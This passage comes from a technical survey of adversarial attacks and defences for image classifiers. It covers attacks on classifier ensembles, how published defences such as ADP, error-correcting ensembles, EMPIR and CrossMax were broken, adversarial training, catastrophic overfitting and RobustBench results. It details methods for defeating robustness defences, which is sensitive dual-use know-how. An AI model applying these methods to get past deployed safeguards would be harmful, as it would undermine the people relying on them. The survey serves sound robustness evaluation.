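All the members' logits now share the same coefficients, so a confident member no longer drops out of the gradient. The gradient can still vanish if the averaged logits are extreme, but the usual single-model remedies, such as the DLR loss, then apply. The gradient can also become small or misleading if the members' gradients cancel out.

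Averaging logits also lets an attacker fool the ensemble by fooling only a minority of its members, because nothing limits how far one member can shift the average. If the correct class leads by 4 in two members and trails by 10 in the third, it trails by 0.67 on average, and the ensemble is wrong although two of its three members are right. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) fooled eight-member logit-averaging ensembles while most members still answered correctly.

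The gradient of a majority vote is zero almost everywhere, because the number of votes for a class stays constant until some member changes its label. To get a useful gradient, an attacker can replace each vote with softmax(z_m/τ), which approaches a real vote as τ shrinks. Yu and colleagues used τ = 0.1, which is the same as multiplying the logits by ten and so brings back the problem of overconfidence. For a member choosing between two classes whose logits differ by 2, the slope of the softened vote is about 0.1 at τ = 1 but only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at τ = 0.1.

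Against a vote, it also helps to choose one wrong class t and push every member towards it. As *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) points out, members fooled by an untargeted example may not agree on the same wrong label. One suitable loss sums Carlini and Wagner's penalty over the members:

minimise Σ max(maxᵢ≠ₜ z_m,i − z_m,t + κ, 0).

Each term reaches zero once its member scores class t above every other class by a margin of κ, so the attack then works on the members it hasn't yet fooled. It needs to fool only a majority, so it can also leave out the members that are hardest to fool.

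Yu and colleagues designed MORA (model-reweighing attack) to solve the same problem more generally. At each step, it reweights each member's gradient according to how easy that member is to attack, which it estimates from the gradient of the difference between the ensemble's output and the member's. They tested it under all three aggregation rules and report that it often converged orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks and succeeded more often.

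### Training the members to differ

Four well-known methods add a term to the training loss that penalises similarity between members. All four normally average their members' probabilities.

ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), by Pang and colleagues, looks at the wrong classes. It removes the correct class from each member's probabilities, scales the remaining lists to unit length and treats them as vectors. Training minimises

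Σ L_m − α · H − β · V²,

where H is the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction and V is the volume the vectors span. The volume is zero if two members spread their leftover probability in the same way, so the penalty rewards members for having different second choices. Nothing in it directly controls how the members respond to a perturbation.

ADP's developers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the developers' PGD attack took only ten steps of ε/10 each. Those steps cover a total distance of ε, so a pixel value that moves the wrong way once may never reach the edge of the budget. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and increasing it to 250 reduced accuracy to 10%. Repeating the attack three times from random starts reduced it to 7%.

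The remaining images seemed hard for PGD, so Tramèr and colleagues switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary towards the original image, as Boundary Attack does. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%. The original evaluation had relied on BIM, PGD and a version with momentum, which are nearly identical attacks.

GAL (gradient alignment loss), by Kariyappa and Qureshi, penalises the cosine similarity between members' input gradients. These gradients are closer to what an attacker uses, but members with different gradients can still have similar decision boundaries. When Yang and colleagues trained three members with GAL, over 80% of adversarial examples still transferred between two of them, compared with 60–70% for ADP.

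DVERGE, Yang and colleagues' own method, targets the weaknesses themselves. Take a picture of a frog, x, and a picture of a truck, x_s. The method looks for a slightly altered truck that produces the same activity as the frog in some layer l of member j:

x′ = argmin over u of ‖fⱼˡ(u) − fⱼˡ(x)‖₂², subject to ‖u − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε.

A person still sees a truck, but member j detects a frog. The method then trains the other members to label x′ as a truck, which teaches them not to rely on the patterns that misled j. Each member takes a turn as j, and the method picks a layer at random for each pass through the training data. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't require any member to resist attacks on itself, so each may keep weaknesses that the others don't share. Training three members took 10.5 hours, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training and one hour for ordinary training.

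The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for three-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, in percentages. The transfer attack used ordinary surrogate ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, and an image counted as correct only if the tested ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack, ε = 0.03 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.01 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.03 |
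|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 44.1 |

Yang and colleagues acknowledged DVERGE's low white-box figures. They presented it as a defence against transfer attacks and recommended adding adversarial training for white-box ones. Its low transfer rates are not evidence of general robustness.

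The fourth method comes from *TRS* (2021), which is also the source of the bound on transfer that Zimmer and Karame used. (Its first author is a different Yang.) It minimises

(1/N) · Σ L_CE(Fᵢ(x), y) + (2/(N(N − 1))) · Σ L_TRS(Fᵢ, Fⱼ, x, δ),

where the second sum runs over every pair of the N members. L_TRS penalises similar gradients, as GAL does, and also penalises a loss that curves sharply. Smoothness matters because gradients that are orthogonal at the original image tell the defender little if they change direction a short distance away.

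Yu and colleagues tested all four methods. They report that most of the ensemble defences they examined had accuracy at or near 0% within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar test set with 100 classes.

A defender might try to stop joint attacks by choosing one member at random for each input. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested this with members trained by ADP, DVERGE and TRS. The members resisted each other's examples well, but none was robust to an attack on itself. ARC, an attack designed for randomised ensembles, did consistently better than APGD, and much better on DVERGE and TRS. Random choice also loses the main advantage of a majority vote, which still classifies an image correctly when an example fools one member in three. Choosing a member at random would get that image wrong a third of the time.

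### Error-correcting codes and low-precision members

ADP was one of three ensembles among the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. The other two make their members differ by design instead of through a penalty.

Verma and Swami gave each member a different yes-or-no task. Every class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and each member predicts one digit. For example, a member might learn to output 1 for cats, ships and frogs and 0 for everything else. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the members' combined output. Ten classes need at least four digits, and extra digits should let the ensemble tolerate a few wrong members, as in an error-correcting code.

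The defence's developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and almost 40% at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. They argued that the defence did not mask gradients because accuracy fell as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it did, because accuracy should have been much lower at 0.5.

The code squeezed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and then took another logarithm to compute the loss. This sequence is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and used a loss based on logits, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step, not only the last, which brought accuracy below 5%.

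EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues, takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers with different precision. One uses full precision, another uses 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and the third uses 2 bits for both. The developers' white-box attack already used a BPDA-style gradient for the rounding, so it was reasonable. They reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1.

Tramèr and colleagues began with the simplest joint loss they could think of, cross-entropy on the average of the three members' probabilities. They knew this loss didn't match a majority vote, in which an attacker needs to fool only two of the three members. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% after 100 iterations at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original budget. A tester should therefore try the plain average before anything more elaborate, although a failure with it would prove little.

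### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A later defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), combined several of these ideas with random preprocessing. The paper reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figure was close to the best published results, and the CIFAR-100 figure was about 5 points above the previous record.

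The defence makes four copies of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds noise to each copy, enlarges it to full size and adds noise again, along with small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. It stacks the copies into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. The small, constant movements of the human eye inspired the design. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reasoned that a classifier given several noisy versions at once would be harder to fool with a fine pattern of changes.

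The members of this ensemble are linear classifiers, each of which predicts from the output of a different layer of a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still classified it as a dog. Attacks on early, middle and late layers mostly affected only nearby layers. This is again low transfer between members, and the evidence has the same weakness as before because it describes attacks on one layer at a time.

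CrossMax is the aggregation rule. It takes its inspiration from a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that one extreme bid can't set the price. CrossMax works as follows:

1. For each member, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
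3. Give each class the median of its members' scores, or the third-highest score when the members are layers of one network. The class with the highest result wins.

Suppose the correct class is cat, and an attack has given one of three members an extreme preference for dog.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A, logits | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Member B, logits | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Member C, logits (fooled) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
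| **Average of the logits** | **3.0** | **8.7** | **0.3** |
| Member A after both subtractions | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Member B after both subtractions | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Member C after both subtractions | −20 | 0 | −17 |
| **Median (CrossMax)** | **0** | **−1** | **−2** |

The plain average chooses dog, while CrossMax chooses cat. But CrossMax also makes the ensemble hard to attack by disrupting the gradients that attacks follow, which is different from making it robust. Cat's score stays at exactly 0 as long as two of the three members rank cat first, however their logits change, so its gradient is zero. The scores for dog and ship have gradients, but these come from whichever member's score is in the middle, and that member can change from one step to the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker and saw it as a strength. In a test with ten separately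 trained networks at 4/255, CrossMax raised measured accuracy from 4% to 22%, while reversing the order of the two subtractions reduced it to 0%. They concluded from similar experiments on the full defence that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients.

Some of their other evidence was more persuasive. Attacks on the defended model often produced changes that a person could interpret, such as features of the target class, which is common in robust models. Zhang and colleagues point out that such changes don't prove that a model is robust, because a model can have interpretable gradients and still be easy to fool.

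### From 62% to 11%

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, lower than the 72% in the original paper, which came from larger, unreleased models. They first looked for signs of gradient masking. Plots of the loss around an image were full of sharp spikes. Most of these disappeared when they held the randomness fixed, but a misleading dip remained. The original attack's 60% pass rate on the unit test also suggested gradient masking.

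They then improved the attack one step at a time, measuring accuracy at 8/255 on 100 images. The table starts with PGD, and each later row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Examples made on a copy that averages logits | 32.6 | 22.2 |
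| EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the randomness. The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an ordinary average. That drop alone could have meant either that CrossMax provided real robustness or that it had been blocking the attack. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished examples on the original defence, which still used CrossMax. The examples still worked, and worked better than examples made directly on that defence, so CrossMax had been masking gradients.

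EOT lowered accuracy by another 5 points. Randomness may have mattered more than this figure suggests, because the last row also includes up to 100 random draws per step, along with up to 400 steps and a loss based on logits. The order of the changes also affects how much each one appears to contribute.

A second group, Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, tested the defence at the same time with APGD. They also attacked a copy that averaged logits, and used 100 draws per step. They limited the change to three times the budget early in the attack, then to twice the budget, and finally to the budget itself for the last 40% of the steps. With 1,000 steps, this cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%, and combining the two groups' attacks cut it to 10.9%.

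An attack can temporarily exceed the budget, since only the finished image has to stay within it. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, the finished images exceeded it too, because each stage of the attack measured its 8/255 from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image. Fort found the bug. The researchers then adopted a separate script to check their saved images, which also let them look at the images themselves.

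The defenders relied on a standard attack that their own aggregation rule had weakened, and the attackers accepted a result that looked like what they expected. The corrected accuracy is far below the accuracy measured with AutoAttack, but it is still above the 0% typical of undefended networks, so the defence may provide a little real robustness.

### What an ensemble still adds

Ensembles can do better against attackers who lack white-box access. Under transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates at a budget of 0.03, DVERGE's accuracy rose from 51% with three members to 55% with five and 65% with eight, while ordinary ensembles of every size stayed at 0%. When Yang and colleagues let the attacker train surrogates with DVERGE too, the ensembles' accuracy fell to 24%, 27% and 32% respectively, so about half of the protection depended on the attacker not knowing, or not copying, the training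 method.

Tests by Zimmer and Karame in 2025 found that, at an ordinary learning rate, ensembles with more members were more accurate under transfer attack but less accurate on clean data. Each member was trained on a separate share of the data. Accuracy under attack was 7% with three members, 45% with five and 63% with seven, while clean accuracy fell from 92% with three members to 86% with seven.

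Ensembles whose members were each trained on all the data helped against Square Attack with 500 queries, although they gave no protection against transfer. Accuracy rose from 26% for a single model to 37% for three members and 40% for five, and adding two more made no difference.

Robust members also give an ensemble some protection against white-box attacks. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), an ensemble of four adversarially trained networks kept 49.7% accuracy under attack, while its members kept 23.7% to 43.9% when attacked separately. One suggested explanation is that members are more confident on the images where they are robust, so their correct answers count for more in the average. But the best member was slightly less robust than a single model that Madry and colleagues had trained, so the ensemble's gain over one good model is smaller than its gain over its own members.

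Yang and colleagues found that adding adversarially trained members to an ensemble barely improved white-box accuracy. At a budget of 0.03, it was 48.2% with three members, 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight. Adding DVERGE's training to the eight-member ensemble raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0% and accuracy under transfer attack from 74.9% to 76.8%, but lowered white-box accuracy from 48.9% to 40.8%. They attribute this trade-off to the networks' limited capacity, because capacity used for varied but fragile patterns is unavailable for robust ones.

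The choice of training examples may ease this conflict. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) trains ensembles on examples meant to fool every member as well as the ensemble as a whole. It reports better robustness under PGD than training on ordinary PGD examples, and a lower rate of examples that fool all members at once. Such an ensemble runs every member on every input, so a fair test would compare it with a single adversarially trained network that uses the same total computation, and attack both with equal care.

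## Adversarial training against other attacks within the same budget

Adversarial training uses examples from one particular attack, but a real attacker can choose another. That attack may use a different algorithm within the same norm and budget, or it may make a different kind of change altogether. The formula behind adversarial training implies resistance only in the first case.

### The min-max formula and one training step

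Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the average runs over labelled images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, which is to find parameters that keep even this worst loss low. If training brought the inner maximum close to zero for an image, no change within the budget could fool the model on it, whatever algorithm the attacker used.

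Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and randomly crop and flip them.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Run seven PGD steps of size 2 on each image while holding the parameters fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
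5. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss, then start again with a new batch.

Each training step computes seven gradients for the attack and one for the update, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary training step. When an image appears again during training, the attack starts from a new random point and targets a slightly different model.

Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the image fixed. Because δ already maximizes the loss, adjusting it slightly would barely increase the loss, so the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial examples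 fall steadily during training.

### Why training on PGD helps against other algorithms

A model trained on PGD might be robust only to PGD. To test whether other gradient attacks could find points with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a model robust to PGD should be robust to all such attacks. Random restarts can't rule out a rare point with a much higher loss, but they suggest that gradient attacks would be unlikely to find it.

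Their CIFAR-10 model was 87.3% accurate on clean images. The table shows its accuracy, in percentages, under attacks prepared on three different networks.

| Attack | The model itself | A separately trained copy | A copy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1 | 67.0 | 85.6 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 | 64.2 | 86.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 | – | – |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 46.8 | 78.7 | – |

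Carlini and Wagner's loss, which was not used in training, gave a slightly weaker attack than 20 steps of ordinary PGD. Iterative attacks beat FGSM and white-box attacks beat transfer, as a tester should expect without gradient masking. A static test can be misleading here, because a red team that replayed examples from the undefended network would report about 86% accuracy (last column), almost double the white-box figure.

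Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for this defence at ε = 0.031 when they re-tested the defences from ICLR 2018 papers. Most of the others failed because something in them kept attackers from getting a useful gradient. An adversarially trained model is an ordinary network with different parameters, so it has no rounding, randomness or long loop for an attacker to work around. Its developers had also tested it with strong attacks and run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend, so they did not overstate its robustness. Later attacks have lowered the figure only a little. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a network from the same work with 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

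The other defence that survived was cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues. It uses an iterative attack on a first model to make adversarial examples, adds them to the training data, and then trains a second model using only one-step attacks, to save time. The claim made for it was accurate, but the defence is weak. It kept 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%.

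### How one-step training goes wrong

Replacing seven PGD steps with a single FGSM step makes training much cheaper. The developer then minimises

E[ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y) ].

The parameters θ now appear in both the loss and the attack. Training can lower the loss by making the model robust, or by changing the gradient at x so that FGSM produces a harmless perturbation. PGD also depends on θ, but it is harder to weaken this way because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

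Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and an attacker can change it by up to 8. The loss is 0.2 at 0, 3 at +8 and 0.1 at −8, so the attacker should increase the input. If training creates a tiny dip in the loss just to the right of 0, the gradient at 0 becomes negative, and FGSM moves the input to −8. The developer then records a loss of 0.1, although the loss at +8 is still 3.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this in Inception v3, an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks with budgets of up to 16/256. Each training attack stepped towards the class that the model considered least likely. They also devised an attack that takes a random step of half the budget, to get away from any distortion around the original image, and then a single gradient step with the other half. The table gives percentage accuracy at 16/256.

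| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| One gradient step | 30.4 | 73.4 |
| One gradient step, made on another network (Inception v4) | 56.2 | 63.7 |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7 | 41.7 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 20.0 | 35.2 |

The second network appears almost as accurate against the attack it trained on as it is on clean images. Transferred examples fool it more often than white-box ones, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. A random first step also works better than a first step along the gradient, so the network's gradients are a worse guide than chance. Examples made on this network are less effective even against undefended networks, so the training weakened the attack itself, in addition to teaching the model any resistance. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system scores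 well on its stated objective without doing what its designer wanted.

Researchers call the abrupt form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Training appears to go well until, often within one pass through the data, accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under the training attack stays high. For example, an MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained with their random-start attack reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

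Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD at large perturbation budgets, but that the loss is often close enough to linear at small budgets for FGSM to be a reasonable training attack.

One-step training can work if the developer tunes the step size and stops training in time, as Wong and colleagues showed in 2020. Their small CIFAR-10 network has 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench, about the same as the much larger network from 2017. On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 has 26.24%, while two ResNet-50s trained with several steps have 29.22% and 34.96%, so one-step training still seems to sacrifice some robustness. A collapse will not show up in the training loss, so a developer who uses one-step training should run PGD on a few hundred held-out images after every pass through the data.

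### Ensemble Adversarial Training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which makes some of the adversarial training examples on other networks. These networks are already trained and stay fixed, so the new model can't lower its loss by weakening their gradients. In each batch, adversarial examples replace half of the images, and they all come from one network, chosen at random from the current model and the fixed ones. Despite the method's name, it produces a single model, not a group of models that vote.

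To test it, they transferred 20 attacks from three networks not used in training. The last column gives accuracy under the single most successful attack. Counting an image as misclassified if any of the 20 succeeded would have given lower figures. All values are percentages on ImageNet at 16/256.

| Network and training | Clean | One-step white-box | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0 | 30.4 | 48.8 |
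| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 78.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| Inception v3, with two fixed networks | 76.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Inception v3, with three fixed networks | 75.8 | 56.7 | 66.6 |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two fixed networks | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

The method raised accuracy against transfer attacks by about 7 points for each network and lowered clean accuracy by up to 2 points. Adding a third fixed network gave almost no further gain. The benefit seems to come mainly from separating the attack from the model, and much less from the variety of sources.

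White-box attacks still succeeded. Against iterative attacks or attacks with a random first step, the new models did about as badly as the model trained only on one-step attacks, with accuracy of around 35% under the random-start attack.

The gains against transfer didn't last either. Tramèr and colleagues had proved a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, which holds if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Their best model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. By April 2020, they reported that a newer transfer attack by Wu and colleagues had reduced the same model's accuracy to 22% at 16/255. Researchers had found better ways to make examples transfer, so the bound's condition no longer held.

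That competition also shows that a high average can hide poor results against particular attacks. The winner averaged 95.3% over all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% under some of them. Another team, which randomly altered images before passing them to the model from Tramèr and colleagues, never fell below 53.6%.

### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a convenient check on a PGD result. For well-trained models, accuracy under the two attacks usually differs by a few percentage points. The 2017 CIFAR-10 model scored 45.8% under PGD, and a nearly identical model scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained model by Rice and colleagues scored 53.42% under AutoAttack, compared with 58% in their paper. In a worked example in *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attack a third model on 50 images and get 58% accuracy with basic PGD and 52% with two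 of AutoAttack's four components, a difference of three images.

The gap is much larger for models with misleading gradients, such as Atzmon's defence, where it was nearly 40 points. A gap this large means that the PGD result was wrong, and the tester should find out why. Atzmon's model still had some robustness, but a model with catastrophic overfitting may have none.

A small gap is weaker evidence, because the same problem can weaken both attacks. Three models on RobustBench add a component to an adversarially trained network. The table compares their robust accuracy with that of the original network, in percentages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

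| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, on a network by Rebuffi | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, on a network by Bartoldson | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on a network by Peng | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal features, and the stronger attack on it used BPDA. For the neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, adding examples made on the original network was enough to strengthen the attack. All three components seem to help by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but none of them helps under the stronger attacks. A tester who receives an adversarially trained model with an added component should therefore always attack the original network too and replay those examples on the full model.

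AutoAttack's figures seem reliable for plain adversarially trained networks. Across the 30 models that Scionis and colleagues tested at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, the results from their largest set of attacks never differed from AutoAttack's by more than 0.9 points. The two sets share some methods, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

### RobustBench and the returns to scale

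Croce and colleagues keep the leaderboard's results comparable by restricting which models they accept. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude diffusion purifiers and most of the other defences whose robustness AutoAttack tends to overestimate, leaving mainly adversarially trained networks.

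As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. For ImageNet at 4/255, the best model in RobustBench's downloadable collection as of May 2026 was Swin-L, a large transformer trained with the MIMIR method. It had 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy, only 0.12 points ahead of the next model. Neither list had an entry after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may just have stopped submitting models.

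From the CIFAR-10 entries, we can roughly separate the contributions of better methods, more data and larger networks. In the network names, the first number is the depth and the second, if there is one, is the width.

| Method | Network | Extra training images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Addepalli, 2022 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 88.71 | 57.81 |
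| Gowal, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Gowal, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Additional images | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Gowal, 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| Gowal, 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| Gowal, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

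Better training methods added nearly 14 points of robust accuracy on the same network with no extra data, almost half of the improvement since 2017. Extra images added 8.7 points to Gowal's 2020 model and also raised its clean accuracy. With 100 million synthetic images, a small network was more robust than a far larger one trained without them. Making the network larger still helps, but each increase adds less. With Rebuffi's method and a million synthetic images, increasing the depth from 70 to 106 added only 0.4 points.

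*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also attributes earlier CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images, and strong ImageNet results to larger networks. Croce and colleagues' list includes one ImageNet method in four sizes of the same basic network, and its robust accuracy rises with size, from 49.46% to 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%.

Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why robust networks need to be larger. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around the data points, not just the points themselves, and this takes a more complicated boundary. When they trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well.

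### The cost in clean accuracy

The wider network that Mądry and colleagues used was 95.2% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training, about 8 points more than with PGD training. The gap can be larger on ImageNet. In Croce and colleagues' collection, an ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy, while the most robust ResNet-50 has 64.02%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images partly because it stops a model from using information that an attacker could reverse. Suppose an object's outline identifies it 85% of the time, and no allowed change can hide that outline. Its fine texture identifies it 95% of the time, but a change of 8/255 can imitate the texture of another class. A model that relies on texture is 95% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack, while one that relies on the outline is 85% accurate in both cases. Adversarial training favours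 the outline, so the model loses 10 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, the robust ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary one only if attacks make up more than about 26% of its inputs. The threshold is about 1.5% for the CIFAR-10 leader compared with the ordinary network on the same leaderboard. This comparison favors the leader, which is much larger and was trained on 300 million more images than the ordinary network, but the loss of clean accuracy has clearly become smaller.

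Some developers recover clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, one such pair on RobustBench, is 95.19% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% accurate under an adaptive version of AutoAttack. A single robust network of the same size as the pair's robust member, also trained with 50 million synthetic images, is 93.25% accurate on clean images and 70.69% accurate under attack. The pair is about 2 points more accurate on clean images and about 1 point less accurate under attack, but it requires running a second network on every input.

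## Adversarial training against kinds of change absent from training

The min-max formula covers only the norm and budget that the developer chose, and a real attacker can ignore both. The attacker's changes may closely resemble the training examples, like an ℓ∞ perturbation slightly over the budget, or have almost nothing in common with them, like a sticker on a road sign. A red team can start with changes close to the training examples and try progressively less similar ones to find where the robustness ends.

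### A larger budget

The smallest change from training is to keep the same norm and raise the budget. In their 2026 tests of 30 defences, Scionis and colleagues found pairs of models in which the more robust model at the usual budget became the less robust one at a larger budget. Under ℓ∞ they found only one such pair, both ImageNet networks. But all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking as the budget varied, so most of the reordering seems to happen below the usual budget. Tests should therefore include smaller budgets as well as larger ones.

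To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues use a Defense Optimality Index (DOI):

DOI = area under the model's robustness curve / area under the best curve.

The best curve belongs to an imaginary defence that matches, on each image, whichever tested model resists the largest change. The area under a curve equals the average size of the smallest change that fools the model, counting zero for images it already gets wrong. Suppose the smallest changes that fool model A on two images are 3 and 9, and those that fool model B are 5 and 6. The averages are 6 for A, 5.5 for B and 7 for the imaginary defence (from 5 and 9), so A scores 6/7, or 86%, and B scores 5.5/7, or 79%. But at a budget of 4, B still classifies both images correctly and A only one. The index is useful when the attacker's budget is unknown, but the curve is more useful to a defender who knows it.

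Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how far training at one budget helps at others. For each attack, they compute

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies at those sizes among networks trained on that attack).

The experiment used ResNet-50s trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. A network trained at only 1/255 scored 46, compared with 7 for ordinary training and 89 for training at 16/255. Training at a small budget therefore gives some protection against much larger perturbations.

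### Another norm

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on a CIFAR-10 image defines a box in 3,072 dimensions, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 defines a ball. At a corner of the box, every value changes by 0.03, so the ℓ2 length of the change is 0.03 × √3,072 ≈ 1.66, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ball also extends outside the box, because it allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 17 times the ℓ∞ budget. The largest ball that fits inside the box has a radius of 0.03, so even a perfect ℓ∞ defence guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to 0.03.

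In practice, more robustness carries over from ℓ∞ training to ℓ2 attacks, because most of the ℓ2 ball lies in or near the ℓ∞ box. A change of length 0.5 in a random direction moves a typical input value by about 0.009 and the most affected value by about 0.033. An ℓ2 attacker has to concentrate the change on a few values to get far outside the box. By contrast, ℓ∞ attacks change most values by close to the maximum allowed, which moves the input towards a corner of the box, far outside the ball.

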